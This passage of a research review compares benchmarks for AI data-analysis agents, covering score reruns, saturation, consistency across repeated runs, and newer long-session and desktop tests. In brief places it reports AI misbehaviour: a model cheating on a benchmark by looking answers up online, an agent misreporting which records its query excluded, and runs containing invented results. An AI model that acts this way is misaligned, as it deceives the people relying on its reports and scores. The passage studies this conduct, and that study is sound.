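| Effect of the agent, in points | +19.0 | −5.5 |
| Stated number of questions | 257 | 258 |
| Counting rule | "Accuracy", not defined further | All-or-nothing, plus two scores with partial credit |
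| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0 | 0, but 0.2 for the baseline |

The baseline in the rerun is ReAct. *Data Interpreter* labels its own baseline of 75.92% as having no agent, but it gives the same label to Hu and colleagues' 78.99%, which GPT-4 achieved in a ReAct scaffold with a sandbox. Nie and colleagues' no-data experiment suggests that a model with no access to the files is very unlikely to have scored as high as 75.92%. The 19-point gain is therefore probably over a simpler scaffold, not a bare model.

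A weaker model in the rerun is an unlikely explanation. Both papers name the model only as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in several versions. But GPT-4o's baseline score was higher in the rerun than in the original, so the version that You and colleagues used does not seem to have been worse at these questions.

The counting rule can explain only a small part of the gap. With partial credit for each question, Data Interpreter scored 79.97% in the rerun. If the original score also used partial credit, the gap would still be 15 points.

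The prompts may have contributed more. Hu and colleagues withheld the answer format from the agent, but the prompts printed in *Data Interpreter* include it, and that paper mentions no reformatting. You and colleagues do not describe how they gave Data Interpreter the format or extracted its answers. If their grader rejected correct answers for being in the wrong format, the score would be too low. GPT-4 lost 6.2 points without reformatting in the original tests, so formatting could explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

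The question sets may also have differed. *Data Interpreter* lists three scores from its own runs with GPT-4: 75.21% for the baseline, 73.55% for Data Interpreter and 71.49% for AutoGen. The only total up to 257 that fits all three is 242, with 182, 178 and 173 correct answers. 242 is also the total that fits XAgent's score in the original results. The 94.93% is only a hundredth of a point below 244/257, so a rounding error could explain the difference. The smaller totals that fit exactly are 138 and 217. If the agent got 206 of 217 questions right and the other 40 had counted as wrong, its score would have been 80.2%, much closer to the rerun. The paper does not say that the team left out questions, but the arithmetic is a good reason to ask for the individual results.

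You and colleagues may also have run a later version of Data Interpreter, whose code is public, or used different settings. They attribute the gap to differences in set-up or to details missing from the original paper, which doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

The cleaned question set by Nie and colleagues allows a rough check of Data Interpreter's 94.93%. GPT-4o answered 167 of the set's 181 questions correctly. If it had also answered all 76 removed questions correctly, it would have scored 243 out of 257, or 94.6%. A perfect result on the removed questions is implausible because many were ambiguous or had unsuitable reference answers. To reach 94.93%, Data Interpreter would have had to do better than GPT-4o on the sound questions or match many faulty reference answers. Its score is therefore probably too high for the full set under the usual rules.

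The rerun is not neutral either, because You et al. were presenting a rival agent. That agent scored 85.99%, which is lower than the original figure for Data Interpreter. Still, a score below the ReAct baseline does not by itself indicate a faulty run, since AutoGen also scored below it in the same tests, at 73.54%. Without logs from both teams, neither the original score nor the rerun score is a sound basis for ranking Data Interpreter against other agents.

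### DatawiseAgent on all three suites

DatawiseAgent is useful for comparing the suites because You et al. tested it on InfiAgent-DABench, MatplotBench and the modelling half of DSBench. The agent writes and runs code in small steps. When the code fails, it enters a repair stage, then replaces the failed attempts with a clean version so that old errors do not affect later steps. After each subtask, it decides whether to continue, finish, or retry the subtask another way.

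| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent-DABench, all-or-nothing accuracy | 85.99% | 82.88% | 81.71% |
| MatplotBench, average score with visual feedback | 64.33 | 58.60 | 61.88 |
| DSBench modelling, RPG | 53.18 | 46.61 | 42.90 |
| DSBench modelling, valid files | 98.64% | 98.64% | 91.89% |

Newer models have replaced all three, but the comparison between scaffolds is still informative. Within DatawiseAgent, the best and worst models are about 4 points apart on InfiAgent-DABench, 6 on MatplotBench and 10 on DSBench. The scaffold made a bigger difference: in tests that You and colleagues ran or cited, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 19.87 to 53.18 on DSBench, depending on the scaffold, and from 45.28 without a scaffold to 64.33 on MatplotBench. In the team's own runs on InfiAgent-DABench, they ranged from 73.54% to 85.99%.

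The most striking gain is in GPT-4o mini's RPG, which was 46.61 in DatawiseAgent, 16.90 in Code Interpreter and 11.24 in AutoGen. Most of the gain seems to come from completing more runs rather than making better predictions. GPT-4o mini produced valid files for 73 of the 74 tasks in DatawiseAgent, 29 in Code Interpreter and 17 in AutoGen. Dividing RPG by the share of tasks with valid files gives averages of 47.3, 43.1 and 48.9 points per valid file. These averages cover different tasks, but the two lower RPG scores mainly reflect failed runs and are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o mini could build a predictive model.

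A gain of this size also makes a ranking by model name misleading. GPT-4o mini in DatawiseAgent scored slightly higher than the much more expensive GPT-4 in AutoGen (46.61 against 45.52). A table without the scaffolds would make the small model look at least as good at modelling as the large one.

It is less clear which part of DatawiseAgent accounts for the improvement. GPT-4o mini's RPG fell to 38.35 without the planning stage and to 43.80 without the repair stages, but both scores are still more than twice its score in Code Interpreter. You et al. did not remove both parts at once, so their combined effect may be larger than these results suggest.

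Some of the gain may come from the execution environment. The team took its rivals' DSBench scores from the original paper, which does not specify the hardware. Its own runs used a computer with 80 processor cores and 512 GB of memory, allowed up to an hour per task, and let the agent install missing libraries. Together AI says such differences between execution environments hinder fair comparisons. Spending also differed, with GPT-4o mini's runs costing $2.13 in DatawiseAgent and $0.10 in AutoGen. Spending cannot fully explain the gain, though, since Code Interpreter cost $2.70 and did far worse. Running all three scaffolds on the same machine with the same limits would show how much the design contributes.

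### DSBench scores since 2024

The best score on the data-analysis half of DSBench rose from 159 of 466 questions (34.12%) in 2024 to 419 (89.9%) in July 2025. The human baseline was 64.06%. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that could browse the web, run code and edit files, achieved the later score. *Walk Before You Run* (Yuan, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) cites the 89.9% and describes it as accuracy with one attempt per question.

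For the modelling half, The Day After AI's news article *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent to Automate Online Tasks and Enhance Productivity* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent scored 85.5% on "relative performance gain", which presumably means RPG. If so, it scored well above both DatawiseAgent's 53.18 and the 65.02 from public Kaggle notebooks. The figure is second-hand, so it deserves less confidence than the data-analysis score.

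An increase of 56 points on the same questions is much too large to be sampling error, but it combines the effects of a better model, a better scaffold and more tools. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the scaffold, time limits or model judge for DSBench.

Web access may also have affected ChatGPT agent's DSBench score, because past ModelOff questions and the outcomes for the benchmark's Kaggle test rows are public. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, OpenAI blocked websites where it had seen the model cheat, had a second model check what the agent read, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong. The announcement describes no such precautions for DSBench. That doesn't show that the agent looked up answers, but without such checks the possibility can't be ruled out.

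OpenAI made its scores easier to compare on SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing spreadsheets. The published scores came from Excel on Windows, while OpenAI used LibreOffice on a Mac, so it also ran GPT-4o in its own set-up. GPT-4o got 13.38% there, compared with the published 15.02% on the same measure. Running the same model in both set-ups shows how much the set-up alone changes a score. Letting ChatGPT agent edit the spreadsheet files directly made a larger difference, raising its score from 35.27% to 45.54%. That is still well below the 71.33% that people scored, although the same announcement reported that ChatGPT agent outscored people on DSBench.

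More recent models still make mistakes on DSBench's harder workbooks. Yuan and colleagues selected 12 of the 38 challenges because their workbooks have complicated structures, such as several tables on one sheet. Each model answered under three conditions: with only the raw files, after writing its own description of the tables and how they relate, and with a correct description prepared in advance. The paper gives detailed results for two of the hardest challenges, one on repairing a faulty financial model and one on assigning vehicles to depots.

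| Challenge and model | Raw files only | Own description first | Correct description supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial model, GPT-5.4 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Depots, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Depots, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

These results cannot be compared directly with ChatGPT agent's 89.9%, which covers both easy and hard challenges. They show that one extra step in the workflow can change the same model's score. With only nine questions, each answer is worth 11 percentage points, so Gemini's fall from nine to seven could be chance. Some of the errors had little to do with analysis. After writing its own description, Claude calculated the right quantities for two questions but chose the wrong letters.

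### Which suites are saturated

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues use an index of how close the top scores are to each other, based on the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation. The formula for SE uses √*n* instead of the number of questions *n*, so that very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated only because of their size.

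This choice matters for a benchmark as small as DAEval-Verified, the cleaned set of 181 questions from InfiAgent-DABench. The best model that Nie and colleagues tested without further training scored 92.82%. If the fifth-best scored 89.50%, as GPT-5.1 did, the standard error is 10.9 points and the index is 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. With all 181 questions in the formula, the standard error is 3.0 points and the index is 0.29, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

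Scores of 92.82% and 89.50% differ by only six questions, so InfiAgent-DABench is effectively saturated. It can still detect a weak model or a broken scaffold, but it can't reliably rank strong agents.

The data-analysis half of DSBench is close to saturation. ChatGPT agent left only 47 questions unsolved in 2025, and some of those may have wrong reference answers. An agent that scored 93% would get about 14 more questions right, but this three-point gain could fall within the sampling error after accounting for questions that share a challenge. However, Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation requires comparable scores from several top models, and the published scores come from different set-ups. The modelling half has more room for improvement because RPG has no upper limit.

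Leading scores on MatplotBench appear to have stagnated well below the maximum. With GPT-4o as the judge, DatawiseAgent reached 64.33 in 2025, and the best comparable score in Yang's 2026 rerun is 67.46, from GPT-5.4-mini in a scaffold modelled on MatPlotAgent. If scores for individual plots have a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the two results are hardly distinguishable. However, Yang's rerun used a small model, so the apparent plateau may come from the choice of model rather than a limit of the benchmark.

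## Repeated runs and the reliability of a single agent

The main scores of the three suites measure how often an agent is right on average, not whether it is right every time or signals when it may be wrong. The formulas in *DSBench* use one answer or one submission file per task. Hu et al. and Yang et al. ran their models at a low or zero temperature, which removes most of the variation between runs.

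Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). The model gives each possible token a score *z*ᵢ and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at *T* = 1, the first has a probability of about 98.6% at *T* = 0.2. At *T* = 0, the model always picks the token with the highest score.

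### Success in one run and success in every run

Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. Two measures, each averaged over all tasks, describe what would happen in *k* of those attempts:

- Success in at least one of *k* runs (pass@*k*) = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- Success in all *k* runs (pass^*k*) = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs and two of those runs are picked at random, there is a 60% chance that it succeeded in both, and it is certain to have succeeded in at least one. Agents with the same average success rate can score very differently on these two measures.

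| Agent | Average score | At least one of five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves each task with probability 0.8 | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

An agent that always solves some tasks and always fails the others can get the same score on a single run as an agent that sometimes solves each task. The consistent agent is better for someone who needs the same kind of report every month and can check once that the agent gets it right. The inconsistent agent is better for someone who can easily recognize a wrong answer, because a few more attempts will almost always produce a right one.

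Real agents are somewhere in between. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of financial-audit tasks, reports results over eight runs. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both averaged 29%, but GLM-5.2 passed 16% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed almost none that consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 69%. It passed 44% of the tasks in every run and 87% in at least one, so its result varied between runs on 43% of the tasks.

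*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models three times on each of 97 industrial data-analysis tasks. Each model solved between 23% and 37% of the tasks at least once, and between 10% and 29% all three times.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows rather than data analysis, a Gemini model fully solved 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight runs, while an Opus model solved 17. But Opus solved six tasks in all eight runs, and Gemini had no task that it solved every time. *Bank-World* also notes that pass^*k* predicts the results of new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same.

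### Repeating the same request

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyze 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to identify people who had been reappointed, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, and test whether the rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran each model ten times at every combination of four temperatures and two ways of prompting, for a total of 480 attempts.

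Results varied even at a temperature of zero. The estimated slope differed in size and sign across runs, although most runs found, as a human analyst did, no significant relationship. Many of the differences arose while the models prepared the data. For example, the way the code sorted tied records changed which one counted as a person's first appointment.

The models in this study wrote code without seeing its output, so they were not acting as data-analysis agents. An agent could have repaired some of the crashes, but it would have had less reason to reconsider the sorting, because the sorting does not cause an error message.

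*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) measured how often agents reach the same yes-or-no conclusion on repeated runs. Each agent analyzed the same 40 simulated samples three times. Half of the samples contained no relationship, and half contained a very weak one.

| Model | Same conclusion in all three runs, no relationship | Same conclusion in all three runs, weak relationship |
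|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80% | 85% |
| Sol | 85% | 70% |
| Terra | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% |

Three coin tosses all land the same way 25% of the time, so Qwen3-32B was no more consistent than chance on the samples with a weak relationship. For the other three models, two runs on the same sample disagreed 12% to 20% of the time. These questions are harder than most in InfiAgent-DABench, which filtered out questions if the answering tool gave inconsistent answers across three trials.

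### Rewording the request and altering the data

In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the data files behind questions from InfiAgent-DABench and AIDABench. Some of the changes should not affect the answer, such as reordering the rows, replacing a column heading with a synonym, or splitting one table into two linked ones. They measured how often each model failed on altered versions of questions it had originally answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average failure rate of the eight models, at 9.10%.

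Part of this rate may be ordinary variation between runs. An agent that answers each question correctly in 91% of runs, whatever the format, would also fail on about 9% of the altered versions. Running the original questions a second time would show how much the alterations contributed. But random variation would not explain why the models had the most trouble with changes that affected which rows counted as data and changes that spread the data over several tables.

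*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) found that moving a table's critical rows could change whether a model noticed errors in the data, even when the rows' contents, the question and the right answer stayed the same.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no research question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They made five kinds of change to the data or the request, including adding irrelevant columns and stating a strong belief at the start of the request that the answer was yes. The agent ran 20 times with each kind of change, for a total of 100 runs per dataset. It then did another 100 runs on data in which the team had shuffled each column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

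A "yes" passed the team's checks if the average answer was significantly above 50 and the overlap between the answers on real and shuffled data was within the team's limit of 0.2. The overlap is ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*, where *f* and *g* are the probability densities of the two sets of answers. It is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The other, about student-teacher ratios, had an average of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, so the agent's mild "yes" was partly a response to noise. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" was not well supported for six datasets. The agent wasn't necessarily unreliable on all six, since its average answer for five of them was "no", which may be correct. The risk is that a user runs the agent once and gets a "yes", which was possible for all 11 datasets. Most classifications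 settled within five runs, but the three most ambiguous datasets needed far more.

One of the five changes scrambled the column names, which could mislead a careful person too. Some of the measured instability may therefore be a reasonable response to bad labels.

### Many AI analysts and one dataset

Human analysts also disagree. In one study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the 29 reports on the scale used for the agent. On that scale, 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's runs counted as a "yes".

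Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, including the football data. They fixed the quantity to estimate but let the agents choose how to clean the data and which statistical model to fit. A second model reviewed each run and rejected a third, for reasons such as invented results. The accepted runs on a dataset about television news and political views still included both positive and negative estimates of the effect.

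A single choice can cause most of the disagreement between agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same ten years of stock-market data and six hypotheses. When testing whether trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance between agents, though both measures are defensible. InfiAgent-DABench's constraints would have specified which measure to use, so a high score there doesn't show that runs would agree when a question leaves the measure open.

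Gao and Xiao consider the agents' spread broadly comparable to that of human teams, although the agents' methods were less varied. In an earlier study of similar questions, the differences between 164 human teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within one analysis. The middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 0.6 to 15 times the typical standard error, depending on the hypothesis, and more than three times for four of the six hypotheses. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams had used a method based on relative changes. Gao and Xiao asked the agents for an average yearly change, which may have encouraged them to fit a trend. Runs of the same model also tended to choose the same method. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet chose one family of measures and all those running Opus chose another. Agreement between runs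 of one model is therefore weak evidence that its method is the best.

Written reviews by other AI agents hardly reduced the spread. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, many switched methods, with little sign that they had a reason. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

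*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' conclusions were much closer to those of people. The researchers ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on a question 73 human teams had already studied: whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code concluded that it does in two runs (10%) and Codex in three (15%), compared with eight of 72 human teams (11%).

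The wording of the request can change such conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to choose the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs instead of two, although the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. Codex supported it in five runs instead of three. Giving the agents an anti-immigration belief without this instruction had no clear effect on their conclusions. Bertran and colleagues found the same difference between stating a belief and asking for support. The gap between their most sceptical prompt and one that openly encouraged a search for favourable results was 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

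### Wrong numbers without an error message

Many failures in data analysis produce no error message. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that claims to have excluded trial accounts when its query includes them. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, that had scored zero on three data-analysis benchmarks. It found that 405 of them (69.8%) had returned normal-looking output.

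A silent error is also less likely to trigger a second attempt. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), which uses data from the EU's statistical office, 46 of the 71 programs that ran in the basic setting gave wrong results (64.8%). In the best setting, 18 of 87 did (20.7%), mainly because the agents chose the wrong data filters less often. Programs that failed got another try. These retries gave the exact answer 70% of the time when the agent saw a diagnosis of the problem and 67% of the time when it didn't, so most of the benefit seems to come from trying again.

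Repeating a run exposes a silent error only if the wrong answers differ. The evidence here comes from software repair, because comparable studies of data tasks are lacking. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared five faulty repairs by the same model for each task and found them nearly identical, because the model misread the request in the same way each time. An agent can therefore give the same wrong answer in every run, and a majority vote over those runs would not correct it. The paper also found that different models tended to fail on the same tasks.

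### Stated confidence and stopping when the data do not support an answer

A refusal scores zero in all three suites, so an agent has nothing to lose by guessing.

Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether a model can judge how stable a conclusion is. A supervising agent read each answer and its code, then estimated how many of 100 repeated analyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual share on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, whatever the result. These findings may not apply to estimating the probability that an answer is correct, which is a different task.

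Shi and colleagues also made questions unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary column or adding contradictory values. A model scored 1 if it declined to answer for the right reason, 0.5 if it mentioned a problem but answered anyway, and 0 if it just answered. GPT-5.5 had the best average score, 24.21%. It therefore noticed a problem in at most about 48% of cases, and only if it answered anyway every time it noticed one. Models were especially poor at detecting contradictions.

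Agents may also run the right check and then ignore the result. In the tasks by Peng and colleagues, an agent must, for example, confirm that a production process is stable before calculating how well it meets its specifications. The agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the checks allowed the next step, but only 19% of the time when the checks ruled it out. In 272 of the cases where the next step was ruled out, the agent had reported the decisive value correctly, yet it still took the wrong route in 201 of them.

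This scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. But the error rate is still high for a user who sees only the report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that 47% of the decisions to stop or change course led to reports that acted on invalid evidence.

Telling agents that they were allowed to stop helped some of them stop when they should have. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy in these cases rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy when it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% accuracy when they should have stopped.

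### When a single run is enough

Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and for comparing models the extra runs may be unnecessary. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that an agent solves task *i*, the variance of its score between runs on the same *n* tasks is

(1/*n*²) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The variation in score between runs is zero for an agent that always solves the same tasks. For an agent that solves each of InfiAgent-DABench's 257 questions with probability 0.8, a single run will usually score within five percentage points of the long-run average, so luck alone is very unlikely to produce a ten-point gap between two such agents. Adding new questions would make the comparison more precise than rerunning the same number of existing ones, because it also reduces the error from the choice of questions.

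A single run can therefore show which of two models is better on average when the gap is large, but not when it is only two or three points, as it is between leading models on InfiAgent-DABench. It also doesn't show a user whether an agent will be right next time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study of agents in general, notes that papers often report only a single-run score and rarely give the number of runs.

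Measuring consistency need not take many more attempts. Running 50 of the InfiAgent-DABench questions five times takes 250 attempts, about as many as one pass through the full set. The two agents that both average 80% would then be easy to tell apart, since one would solve about 40 of the 50 questions in all five runs and the other about 16.

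## Tests that imitate working conditions: long sessions, several databases and desktop software

In InfiAgent-DABench, MatplotBench and DSBench, an agent gets one complete request, finds the data in a few files and runs its code directly. At work, a request often depends on what the analyst did earlier. It may also leave out important details, and the data may be in several databases that label the same customer differently. Newer tests include some of these conditions, and agents have scored much lower on most of these tests than on the older suites, where the best scores had reached about 90%.

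### Sessions of about thirty requests

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 68 analysis sessions with 2,225 requests in total, about 33 per session. The agent works in a notebook that keeps its variables throughout each session. It also has to track the analytical state, meaning the filters, definitions, assumptions and earlier results that currently apply.

The table adapts the team's own illustrations of how this state can change. The subject is the "high-activity users" of an app.

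| Request | Cut-off for this answer | Cut-off from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define high-activity users as those with at least 10 sessions | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Compare how many of them stay, by region | 10 | 10 |
| 3. Use 20 sessions as the new cut-off | 20 | 20 |
| 4. What would the result be with 5 sessions? | 5 | 20 |
| 5. Recompute it with the original definition | 10 | 20 |
| 6. Compare the regions again | 20 | 20 |

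Request 3 is an update, request 4 a counterfactual and request 5 a rollback. An agent that sets the cut-off to 5 for request 4 and does not change it back will get request 6 wrong without seeing an error message. In this benchmark, LongDS, a request depends directly on 2.9 earlier ones on average, and the most distant of these is typically 11 requests back.

The sessions come from public Kaggle notebooks. Xu and colleagues converted three notebooks by hand, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used these as examples to convert 74 more. Reviewers with graduate training then corrected the sessions, and the team discarded nine. Public notebooks may be in training data, but GPT-5.4 scored only 1.72% without the data files, so memory and guessing contribute very little to scores.

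Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model in May 2026, with 48.45%. GPT-5.4 scored 43.50% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.56%. Their 95% intervals overlap, and newer models have since replaced all three. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a session.

That drop could come from accumulated mistakes, even if agents don't get worse at analysis as a session goes on. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of making a mistake on each request, and each mistake spoils every later answer. It will be right 98% of the time on the first request but only 0.98³³ ≈ 51% of the time on the 33rd. Real agents make mistakes more often than this, but not every mistake affects later answers.

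The team's error analysis is consistent with this. Codex sorted 3,207 wrong answers by cause, and the largest group were answers that would have been correct if they had not relied on an earlier wrong result. These errors, memory lapses and wrongly chosen states together made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. People who labelled 200 of the cases without seeing Codex's labels agreed with it 81.5% of the time.

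The five models did worst on rollbacks, averaging 22.2%, compared with 28.5% on counterfactuals, 32.2% on updates and 44.4% on requests that set up something new. Some of this gap probably comes from timing, because a rollback needs an earlier state to return to and so tends to come late in a session, when more has already gone wrong. Comparing request types at the same point in a session would separate the effect of timing from the difficulty of each type.

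Xu and colleagues also cleared GPT-5.4's variables once during each session but kept the conversation record. Sessions that had scored low in a run without a reset improved slightly, and those that had scored high got much worse. The team attributes this to the reset removing corrupted results in the first group and useful ones in the second. However, sessions that scored low partly through bad luck would tend to improve in any second run, and lucky high scorers would tend to get worse. A second run without a reset would show how much of the pattern is chance.

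### Users who explain the task bit by bit

The requests in LongDS are fixed in advance, so no user objects when an answer looks wrong. In two earlier benchmarks, a language model plays a user who reacts to the agent.

*IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 25 prediction tasks built from Kaggle notebooks that were less than 90 days old. In each task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays a user who gives the agent insights step by step, such as how to treat outliers or which columns to combine. These come from a script that a language model wrote for each notebook, with about eight insights on average. The agent succeeds if its predictions are at least as good as those of the original notebook.

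Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared first place in 2025, each completing ten of 25 tasks (40%). With so few tasks, the 95% interval for that score runs from about 23% to 59%. These models are also long out of date. OpenAI's o3 produced a valid file for only three tasks and wrote about one piece of code per run. It probably had trouble working with the scaffold, in which case its result is a poor measure of its skill in data analysis.

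The pass mark is a poor measure of how well an agent follows instructions. An agent that does everything the user asks could easily fail because its model starts from a different random seed than the notebook's and scores slightly lower. An agent that ignores the user still passes if it finds a better method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the same score, but Li and colleagues observed that Claude often pressed ahead without waiting for instructions, while Gemini kept asking for confirmation and needed more than three times as many turns.

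The simulated user can also cause failures. It decides when the task is finished, so it may stop before it has passed on every insight, and its wording varies between runs. Rerunning the tasks with another model as the user would show how much the simulated user affects the results.

In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made the simulated user's answers more consistent by basing them on code. Their benchmark, ConDABench, has 1,420 problems from 338 articles, notebooks and scientific papers. In one problem, the agent must work out how the budgets of low-budget horror films relate to their ratings. The reference answer is a correlation of −0.1259, but the question doesn't define "low-budget", so the agent has to ask or guess. If it asks, the simulated user looks at hidden code that produces the reference answer and replies that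 the limit is $1,000,000.

The simulated user must not mention the limit unless the agent asks, or the test would no longer show whether the agent notices that something is missing. The simulated user therefore first classifies each message from the agent as an answer, a request for clarification or a request for confirmation. An answer ends the conversation, even if it is wrong.

The articles rarely include the code behind their numbers, so language models had to reconstruct it. One model wrote code, and another compared the output with the published answer and gave feedback until the output matched. In the horror-film example, this meant trying different budget limits. A wrong limit and a wrong way of cleaning the data could together produce the right number by accident, and the simulated user would then give misleading advice. Such matches should be uncommon, since 1,317 of the problems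 needed fewer than three rounds.

The users in both benchmarks are better informed than many real users. A manager who asks about low-budget films may have no budget limit in mind, may want to see several, or may change the definition after seeing the first result. Xu and colleagues report that conversations in ConDABench are also short, averaging 1.81 turns compared with 9.80 in IDA-Bench.

### Data in several databases that do not match

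*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* describes the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB), which tests agents on scattered and inconsistent data. The results below are for the March 2026 version, which has 54 queries on 12 datasets. The benchmark's team came from two universities and Hasura, which sells a data agent called PromptQL. Hasura's staff interviewed business customers about the questions they ask and how they store their data. The customers' data were confidential, so the team made public datasets messy in similar ways.

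One dataset contains books and reviews. The books are in one database system (PostgreSQL) and the reviews in another (SQLite). A book with the identifier "bid_123" in the first is "bref_123" in the second. The team also removed the column with the publication date and put the date into a sentence about the book. To find the decade with the highest average rating, an agent has to:

1. extract each book's publication year from the text;
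2. match the two kinds of identifier and join the tables;
3. average all the reviews in each decade.

Some agents went wrong at the last step because they averaged the ratings for each book and then averaged those averages. If a decade has one book with a single rating of 5 and another with nine ratings of 3, this method gives 4.0, while the average of all ten ratings is 3.2.

In March 2026 the best of five models, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 38% of the queries correctly in a single run and 69% correctly at least once in 50 runs. In a separate test with five runs per query, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44% in a simple ReAct scaffold and 51% in PromptQL. Staff at Hasura, which makes PromptQL, ran that comparison, so they may have got better results from PromptQL than another team would. Agents in the main test also received hints that real users would rarely provide, for example that the two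 identifier columns refer to the same books.

These averages, like competition-level accuracy in DSBench, give each dataset the same weight. A query in the smallest dataset, which has two queries, therefore counts 6.5 times as much as one in the largest, which has 13.

GPT-5 classified 1,147 wrong answers and attributed 45% to faulty code, 40% to a faulty plan and only 15% to the wrong tables or columns, even though one dataset has 2,754 tables. *Evals for Data Agents*, notes on a talk by DAB's co-author Shreya Shankar, adds that agents often kept to their first plan after the data had contradicted it.

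No model answered any of the three queries about patents, which contain dates in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019". The agents tried to extract these with regular expressions, which missed some of the forms. This was a poor choice, because pandas was installed and includes a date parser. Other queries require sorting news articles by subject, and the agents' limited tools partly explain the failures there. The agents could run database queries and Python, but they had no tool for passing thousands of texts to a language model.

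The *Data Agent Benchmark* page, from EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL, has a public leaderboard that accepts results only from agents that ran every query at least five times.

### Working through a desktop

*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on an Ubuntu desktop with a code editor, a notebook program, a terminal and a browser. The agent sees screenshots and works by moving the mouse and pressing keys. In one setting, it also gets a text description of the buttons and menus. Four experts spent about 400 hours writing the 275 tasks. One task is to compute a new measure from a table of mobile phones, save a bar chart and report which group has the highest average. A Python script checks the resulting files, and a vision model helps grade charts in about a tenth of the tasks.

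In August 2026 the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.70% of the tasks, and GPT-5 came second with 29.81%. Three people, who together covered every task, scored 85.09%. No agent based on an open model reached 1%.

Rahman and colleagues examined why runs failed. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Finding and using things on the screen | Using the terminal | Faulty code | Faulty reasoning |
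|---|---|---|---|---|
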